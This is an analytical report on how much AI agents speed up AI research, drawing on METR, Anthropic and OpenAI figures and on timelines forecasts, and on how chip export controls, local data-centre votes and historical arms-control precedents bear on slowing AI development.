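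METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that making training another 1 percent faster takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. It then ran six models as agents to try to improve on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human labor would have gained about 4 percent.

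Agents did better relative to people on smaller budgets. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. For Opus 4.8 it was about $3,300, and above that amount people achieved more for the same money. This figure depends heavily on the estimate of how much people need to spend to achieve an improvement. If a 1 percent gain cost them $1,000, the horizon would drop to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400.

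The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because their costs include the chips for experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, while the estimate for people covers only labor. METR thinks a better setup would have made the agents much cheaper but wouldn't have helped them find much larger improvements. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of the two newest models' gains.

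In *Expenditure on Agents*, METR's Tom Cunningham (2026) argues that such results fit a general pattern in which agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. As spending rises, agents therefore solve many problems quickly and then almost no more. This is compatible with a finding by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which used METR's data to show that the long tasks models complete cost no more, relative to human labor, than the short ones. Agents are limited mostly by capability, which a new model can improve but a larger budget may not.

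### What the labs report

The best-known figures from inside the labs come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how a model improved the software that runs it.

| Figure | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers produce 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview (median of 130 staff, March 2026) | Staff's impressions of their own output | Errors in those impressions, and limits other than staff time |
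| Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged (May 2026) | Who wrote the lines | The work of directing and checking Claude |
| Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Amount of code | Its quality and its value to research |
| OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents (August 2026) | Use of one input, valued at API prices | Whether research went faster |
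| OpenAI's researchers use 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday (August 2026) | Agents' running time | How much an agent achieves in an hour |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's improvements to low-level chip code helped cut OpenAI's serving costs by 20% | A finished improvement | What engineers would have achieved without it |

The $600 a day is based on API prices, which OpenAI charges outside developers, so the company's own cost is probably lower. But a lab short of chips has to take the compute for its agents from other uses, so managers must expect a good return from it.

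The fourfold estimate, which also appears in Anthropic's published safety documentation for Mythos Preview, has the same weakness as METR's survey, because staff had to imagine working without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. It did ask staff to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the charts in the example above. Thomas Kwa of METR instead starts from the eightfold rise in merged code. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the rise implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

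Anthropic has also studied research decisions. Favaro and Clark's team found 129 moments in real coding sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed various Claude models only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had proposed the better next step. Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the comparisons, up from 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, released about five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the comparisons. Both results matter because a lab can't tell in advance which decisions will turn out badly.

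In another project, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined working hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the way to score it.

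Favaro and Clark's most striking result is a 52-fold speedup of a small training program. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. They warn against treating this as a real training speedup, because the starting program left so much room for improvement. In the NanoGPT contest, where people had already removed most of the inefficiencies, agents gained 1 or 2 percent. The room for improvement in a lab's own training code is probably somewhere between the two.

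In OpenAI's report, over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 fell short of its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

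Judgements about how much AI speeds up AI research can rest on thin evidence. When Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests.

### From faster tasks to faster research

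Research time has the same kind of limit as the two-part training process described earlier: a large speedup of one task gives a smaller speedup of the whole. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for running experiments. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, it takes 1.25 weeks, and the project takes 6.25. The whole project is only 10/6.25 = 1.6 times as fast. In general,

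total speedup = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it already. Once engineers produced more code, people couldn't review it fast enough, and review became the bottleneck.

Better taste could shorten the other half of the project. If well-chosen experiments made those five weeks 2.3 times as productive, they would shrink to about 2.2 weeks, and the whole project would be 2.9 times as fast as before. This is only an illustration, because TasteVal's figure comes from small tasks on one chip. Forecasters care about taste as well as coding because labs spend most of their research compute on experiments and other work that never becomes a released model.

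Estimates of how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fivefold speedup of people's work would be enough to double overall progress. It quotes Anthropic's view that doubling would take about ten times the uplift the company had observed, or roughly 40-fold. In the formula above, a doubling takes a 40-fold speedup if people's work is 51 percent of the total and a fivefold speedup if it is 62.5 percent. A modest disagreement about that share can therefore produce an eightfold disagreement about the speedup needed.

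### Superhuman researchers in 2027?

The AI Futures Project has brought its predictions forward several times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of AI that a lab would rather keep than its human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed the dates but began to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers at the labs. They assume that the part of the speedup above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so that a 1.5-fold speedup would become twofold, then threefold, then fivefold. Small errors in the current speedup estimate can therefore shift the forecast considerably.

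The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that would lead a company to rely on it alone rather than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

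Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8). METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. With the same 80 percent share, AI's contribution would then be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. The low end would be a useful but not extraordinary gain, while the high end would mean that AI already contributes more than all other sources of progress combined.

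TasteVal's results also suggest earlier dates. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's August model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also put it into the growth model by Cunningham and colleagues, where progress would sustain its own acceleration for most plausible values of the other inputs if AI ran the whole lab. If a third of the research budget still went to people, this would happen for only some of those values, and for none if experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. Both calculations assume that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on TasteVal's small tasks.

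The main reason to doubt the November forecast is that the recent acceleration may not last. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, disputes the usual assumption that better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. In his model, each new generation of agents quickly finds the improvements within its reach, like a picker taking apples from the lower branches. Progress jumps, then the agents' returns fall, and the lab goes back to relying on people until a better AI model arrives. If METR measured Anthropic just after such a jump, extrapolating from that rate would predict superhuman researchers much too early.

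The NanoGPT runs fit this account, because the agents gained a little and then nearly stopped improving. But if new models arrive often enough and each gets much further than the last, the jumps could add up to nearly steady acceleration. TasteVal gives some support for this, since 43 percent of attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 were still improving after 30 chip-hours, compared with 21 percent for the older GPT-5. Repeated estimates of Anthropic's pace would help settle the matter, particularly if METR made them several months after a new model came into use, when Cunningham would expect progress to have slowed again.

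## What chip export controls and opposition to data centres have shown

Most of the evidence so far comes from years in which compute grew without serious interruption, with two partial exceptions. Since 2022, the US government has limited China's access to advanced chips, and more recently American towns have begun to refuse data centres. Economists can sometimes use such events as natural experiments, comparing firms that lost access to something with similar firms that didn't. These two cases could help show how much AI developers depend on compute and whether anyone can hold back its growth.

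### How the chip controls work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, began to require licences for exporting to China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some of the machines that make them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rule applied to fast chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which was nearly as fast as the H100 at AI calculations but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

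A year later, BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one based on performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power divided by its area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers from sending chips on to China (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls (Covington, 2024). AI chips depend on such memory, so this also made it harder for China to build good chips of its own.

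Policy then changed direction several times. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide and capped chips for many countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Four months later, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. That summer the White House lifted its recent ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. In January 2026, BIS began to judge licence applications for chips such as the more powerful H200 separately instead of presuming that it would refuse them, as Baker McKenzie (2026) reported. Exporters had to show that they would send China at most half as much computing power as went to American customers.

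None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese lab from renting chips that stayed in another country. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. A new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, departs from that advice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers and foreign data centres now need a licence if a data centre gives companies based in China the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. Existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get one. Data centres that share a workload count as one, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a lab can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between several small sites.

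The limit is low for a modern training run. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 750 H100s would take five months to complete a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of the runs behind China's best open-weight models of 2025. But the rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale's lawyers question whether BIS has the authority to regulate a service, since Congress has not passed a bill that would have granted that authority.

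### How Chinese labs adapted

DeepSeek, the best-known early case, trained its V3 model on H800s. Its engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory to process than the usual 16-bit ones. They also wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them, which partly made up for the H800's slow connections. Other labs have also pursued efficiency. Moonshot, a Beijing lab, says its Kimi K3 design turns extra compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*.

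Chinese labs have also found ways to use American chips. Moonshot trains on rented chips and prefers foreign providers. Some firms appear to have bought smuggled ones. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. At the prices given earlier, the $3.2 billion difference would equip about an eighth of a one-gigawatt data centre.

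Chinese chips are a slower alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, and reads its memory about a fifth as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. A lab can compensate by using more chips if it has enough electricity, and China generates about twice as much as the United States. But Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that cheap power can't make up for China's shortage of advanced chips and memory. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can operate reliably through long training runs.

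Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, reduces the need for compute in another way. Anthropic says it observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. An anonymous source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have since made copying harder, and that Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

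The chip shortage may also help explain why Chinese labs publish their models' weights. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it had too few chips to serve users quickly. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* points out that open weights let companies with better access to chips run the models for customers. If the shortage did encourage labs to publish weights, export controls meant to contain China's AI have also made its models easier for everyone else to obtain.

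### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months (CAISI (2026)). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was only about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that weren't public, so its figure is probably the better guide. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a GPT model released six months earlier.

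The gap also depends on the task. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Stanford's AI Index came to a very different conclusion, describing the gap as effectively closed because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). But a small difference in score can represent many months of work if progress on that measure is slow. Conversely, if the leaders speed up, a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in capability.

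The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months. It reports scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the difference on the same index at only 11 or 12 points, so the size of any recent change is unclear.

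Moonshot's major releases could slow from one every six months to one every year or more if the company lost all overseas access to computing power, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters. The person said that computing capacity available in China couldn't fill the gap. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and the same person thought K4 might not arrive until the middle of 2027. This is an anonymous forecast about the worst case, and Moonshot depends on foreign data centres more than most Chinese labs do. Still, it suggests that one of China's most efficient labs doesn't expect better methods to make up for losing foreign chips.

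### Did scarcity help or hurt?

Some observers think the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, says that Moonshot developed its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough chips. Others think the controls held Chinese labs back. Qian points out that a shortage of compute gives researchers less freedom to try new ideas, which also makes it harder for Chinese labs to recruit people working in the United States.

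Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on its capabilities index give some support to both views.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
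| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute but scored only 5 points lower. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so Kimi should have scored 18 points lower. Moonshot, its developer, made up the other 13 through better methods, three more months of general progress and perhaps distillation. OpenAI's own small model, gpt-oss-120b, also scored 6 or 7 points higher than expected for its compute, so a lab with plenty of chips could achieve some of this efficiency too.

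Scarcity doesn't seem to have made algorithms improve unusually fast. From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking, the best score among the Chinese models in the table rose by 6 points with almost no increase in training compute. That is equivalent to a 2.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency in less than ten months, or about threefold a year. Measuring from R1 to Qwen3 gives a little over fourfold a year. Both rates are within the ordinary range of estimates, though the scores are uncertain by several points. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, attributes many of Kimi K3's gains to its much larger size and notes that its preliminary score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

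The same conversion suggests that more chips would have helped. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have scored an average of 8 points below the best closed ones since January 2026. Closing that gap would take about 3.4 times as much effective compute. A lab that could do a training run three or four times as large might therefore catch up without new ideas, if it could also run the experiments needed to make it work. On balance, the chip shortage probably led Chinese researchers to focus on saving compute, but it also left them with less capable models than they would otherwise have built.

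No clean comparison can confirm this. The controls began in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so there is hardly any earlier period of chatbot development to compare with. Researchers also can't observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China had kept its access to chips. The controls changed repeatedly, and companies weakened them by smuggling and renting chips. Chinese labs differ from American ones in other ways. At the end of 2025, for example, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

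Distillation also makes the effect of chip controls harder to judge, because it ties the follower's progress to the leader's. If American labs speed up, their Chinese rivals have better models to copy, so the gap may stay the same even if the chip shortage is doing serious harm. The causes of a delay can also be hard to separate, as with Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The company planned to release it in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of stronger safeguards against distillation, according to one of Reuters' sources. The new chip rule could delay it further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards mainly affect post-training and interim releases, while limits on renting computing power affect the large pre-training runs that flagships need.

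The February deadline may provide a better test of whether access to American chips is decisive. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its chips. If American chips are decisive, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than Z.ai and DeepSeek after the deadline. Researchers would have to allow for any licences BIS grants and for how much each lab had been distilling.

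### Towns that refuse data centres

Data centre developers in the United States can buy chips but need sites with the power to run them. Fortune (2026) reported that developers were spreading into new areas in search of faster connections to power, and that angry residents were filling local meetings. A shortage of quick grid connections can therefore create a second constraint, local opposition, by sending developers to farming towns and suburbs that have never dealt with a data centre.

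The first local votes against data centres had limited effects. In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict future data centres (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*), but builders had already started work there on a 1.3-gigawatt site for Oracle and OpenAI. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres throughout the city after a dispute over one proposed project. The measure won 88 percent of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

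In the elections of November 3, 2026, opponents of data centres won almost every local ballot measure on them. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the number of measures as 41 and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives it as 45, both in ten states. The industry's only reported win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings. At least six places approved outright bans, while others approved temporary pauses, limits on energy use or a requirement for public approval. None of the ten states banned data centres statewide.

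Ohio held the most votes on data centres. In Upper Sandusky, a company had proposed a project worth nearly $1 billion, with a 150-megawatt gas plant that would sell power directly to a data centre next door. Nearly 77 percent of voters approved a ban on data centres in the city, and the company said it would take time to evaluate the result. In Piqua, voters approved a ban and removed three city commissioners who had backed a Meta project, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. These results may make officials elsewhere more cautious, even in places that never hold a vote.

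### Less building, or building elsewhere?

These decisions can stop particular projects, but there is no sign yet that they have reduced total computing power. The computing power of chips sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year in mid-2026. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI. Neither figure is a good test of the November votes, because companies had ordered those chips much earlier and many of the affected sites would not have opened for years. A shortage of sites might also first leave chips waiting in warehouses, where they would still count as sold.

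Developers probably have alternatives to most of the sites they lose. The Upper Sandusky plant would have supplied power equal to only 2.5 percent of the 6 gigawatts under construction in North America's main markets. Developers also announced 25 gigawatts of projects in a single quarter, which suggests that they have many sites to choose from. But nobody seems to have tracked the rejected projects to find out how many moved, how long the move took and how many were dropped.

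Moving to another site still takes time, but delays to a few sites have little effect when total capacity is growing quickly. Suppose new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and local opposition delays a tenth of it by one year. The delayed projects that open in a given year were due the year before, when planned capacity was 40 percent as large, so they add 4 percent of the intended total instead of 10. New capacity is therefore 6 percent lower than planned, and at that growth rate the industry makes up the difference in less than a month. If opposition delayed all new capacity by a year, it would be 60 percent lower than planned.

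Wider restrictions would therefore matter much more. In the spring, at least 11 states were considering pauses on new construction, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Campaigners in Ohio want a constitutional amendment to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI data centre in operation uses about 40 times that, so the amendment would keep new frontier-scale sites out of the state. Developers could still build in other states unless those adopted similar limits.

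### Restricting the total

The export controls are evidence that governments can exert some control over computing power. A few companies design and make the most advanced chips and their memory, which allowed one government to restrict what a large and determined country could obtain. The controls were leaky, but Chinese labs still had to plan around them.

Chip export controls don't show that governments can limit the world's total computing power, because the United States never tried to do so and American companies remained free to buy as many chips as they could get. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that can't go to China will usually go to another customer. The November rule may have left some chips idle for now, since Tom's Hardware cites reports of spare computing capacity in Asia, but their owners have a strong reason to rent them to new customers. To slow the growth of total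 computing power, governments would have to restrict chip production or large data centres in their own countries as well as abroad.

Neither case shows whether compute would keep growing if the leading governments acted together to limit it. The experience with China suggests that such a limit would be easier to impose while only a few companies make advanced chips. Chan expects the latest controls to widen the gap between Chinese and American models at first, but also to push Chinese labs towards domestic chips, which would make the labs harder to restrict later.

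## Whether AI development can be slowed, judged by history and current politics

The leading governments would have to act together to limit the world's computing power. Many executives and officials think that is impossible, or at least unwise while China might get ahead. The history of earlier technologies and the politics of the past two years are evidence about whether they are right.

### The case that nobody can stop

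In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued that AI is mathematics and code, which governments can't contain as they contain plutonium, and that the oppression needed to stop AI would destroy the society it was meant to protect (summarized in Aktagon, *Why AI Will Save the World*, 2026). He called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Guzman (2023) reported that he ended with the words "We win, they lose" and wanted companies to be free to build AI as fast as they wished.

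The US government has used similar language. In July 2025, the White House said in *America's AI Action Plan* that the country was in a "race to achieve global dominance". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) statement. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, has since said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson (2026) report in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. These officials were setting a goal, not arguing that nobody could stop the race. But a government that considers delay riskier than imperfect alignment is unlikely to slow down first.

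Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a fuller argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years. In the 1991 Gulf War, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy a huge Iraqi army while losing 292 of its own troops. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and perhaps even a few months if AI improved itself quickly. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it.

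Aschenbrenner argues that racing is the dominant strategy, not that AI is unstoppable. He wants the United States to build a lead and then spend part of it on safety, perhaps by pausing for six months, while imposing limits on other countries as it did with nuclear weapons. His plan works only if a short lead is decisive and the leader is willing to use it for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States would use its lead this way, because the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. They also question whether China would wait quietly while its rival pulled ahead.

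### Critics of the race story

Other writers think the race is partly a story that companies tell because it helps them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has written that the idea of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors for Transformer, gives examples. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign funded by Andreessen's firm warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

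When the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar appeals to foreign competition from Anthropic and Google.

A company can profit from a true warning, so these motives don't show that the warnings are false. Not all commercial interests favour talk of a race, either. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, has said it "does not matter" which country gets there first, according to the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*. The critics also have ties to AI companies. Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

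Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, dispute the idea that AI development is a race. They argue that it has no finish line, that customers can easily switch between models, and that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's progress also helps its competitors. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, without explaining how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* likewise argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology.

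The lack of a finishing line is evidence against AI development being an innovation race, but not against it being an arms race, since arms races never have one. The leaks matter more because they weaken Aschenbrenner's assumption that a lead would last, but they also make algorithms harder to restrain, which supports Andreessen's case. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and unwritten skills. They also accept that self-improving AI might give a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns to prevent it.

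### What the two governments have pursued

China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, but its recent plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. As Transformer points out, the AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state attempt to build AGI would probably require.

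Some evidence is more consistent with a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba's AI business and Z.ai say they want to build AGI. Chatham House reports that Beijing expects private companies to help modernise its armed forces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials told the country's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for security reasons. Published plans are also weak evidence about any secret ones.

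The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing to build AGI. In 2024, a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. But Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, says that winning means the world runs on American technology, so the contest he describes is for customers. For 2024, the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI, roughly 1/400 of the amount Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend on capital projects in 2026.

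The two states compete over military uses and foreign markets, while the contest to build AGI is mainly between American companies. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the Bennett School, a policy institute at Cambridge, suggests that people mistake this corporate contest for one between nations. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race could still create one, as does *Against Aschenbrenner*. In an anecdote from Transformer, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025 complained that the first line of the Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

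### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival in this way before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, some American officials forecast that it would have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting about mass-producing missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, made higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on this "missile gap".

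By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the official estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its own force, overtaking the United States in launchers by about 1970.

One parallel with AI is that the people who know most about a rival may have an interest in exaggerating its strength, and the rival may exaggerate too. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks, for example, made its V4 Pro model look closer to the American frontier than US government testers found it to be. A less comfortable parallel is that better information didn't stop the build-up. By the time it arrived, both political parties, the armed forces and the manufacturers were committed to more missiles.

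### Counting launchers but not warheads

Satellites eventually helped limit the competition. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 and 1,618 respectively. In a separate treaty, they limited missile defences to two sites each, and later to one. Each side checked the other from space and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what it was building. The treaty on defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

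Agreement was possible because missile silos are large, don't move and take a long time to build. It also helped that a small violation, such as hiding a dozen missiles, would not have won a war, because each side had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. AI may have a similar margin for error if followers catch up quickly, as Arbel and Tokson argue, but not if a lead of months could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner argues.

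The freeze also left a large loophole by limiting launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their warhead totals kept rising for years. A treaty that limited chips could have the same weakness, since better algorithms would raise effective compute even if the number of chips stayed the same.

### Technologies that people held back

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The 1972 international ban had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to be civilian. An accidental release of anthrax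 killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the Russian government didn't admit the cause until 1992.

The closest precedent for slowing AI development is a pause in genetic engineering. In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which American funders soon made a condition of their grants. The pause succeeded partly because few laboratories had the necessary skills and most of them depended on the same public funders. It was also short, and the industry that later made billions from the technique hardly existed.

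Human cloning has stayed out of use for decades. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, most people find it repugnant, and few would pay for it given the risk of serious birth defects.

The table compares what helped in these cases with the three forces behind AI.

| What made restraint easier | Example | Compute | Algorithms | Agents |
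|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could count it | Missile launchers | Mostly | No | Only through the chips they run on |
| A little cheating gained little | Missile launchers | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
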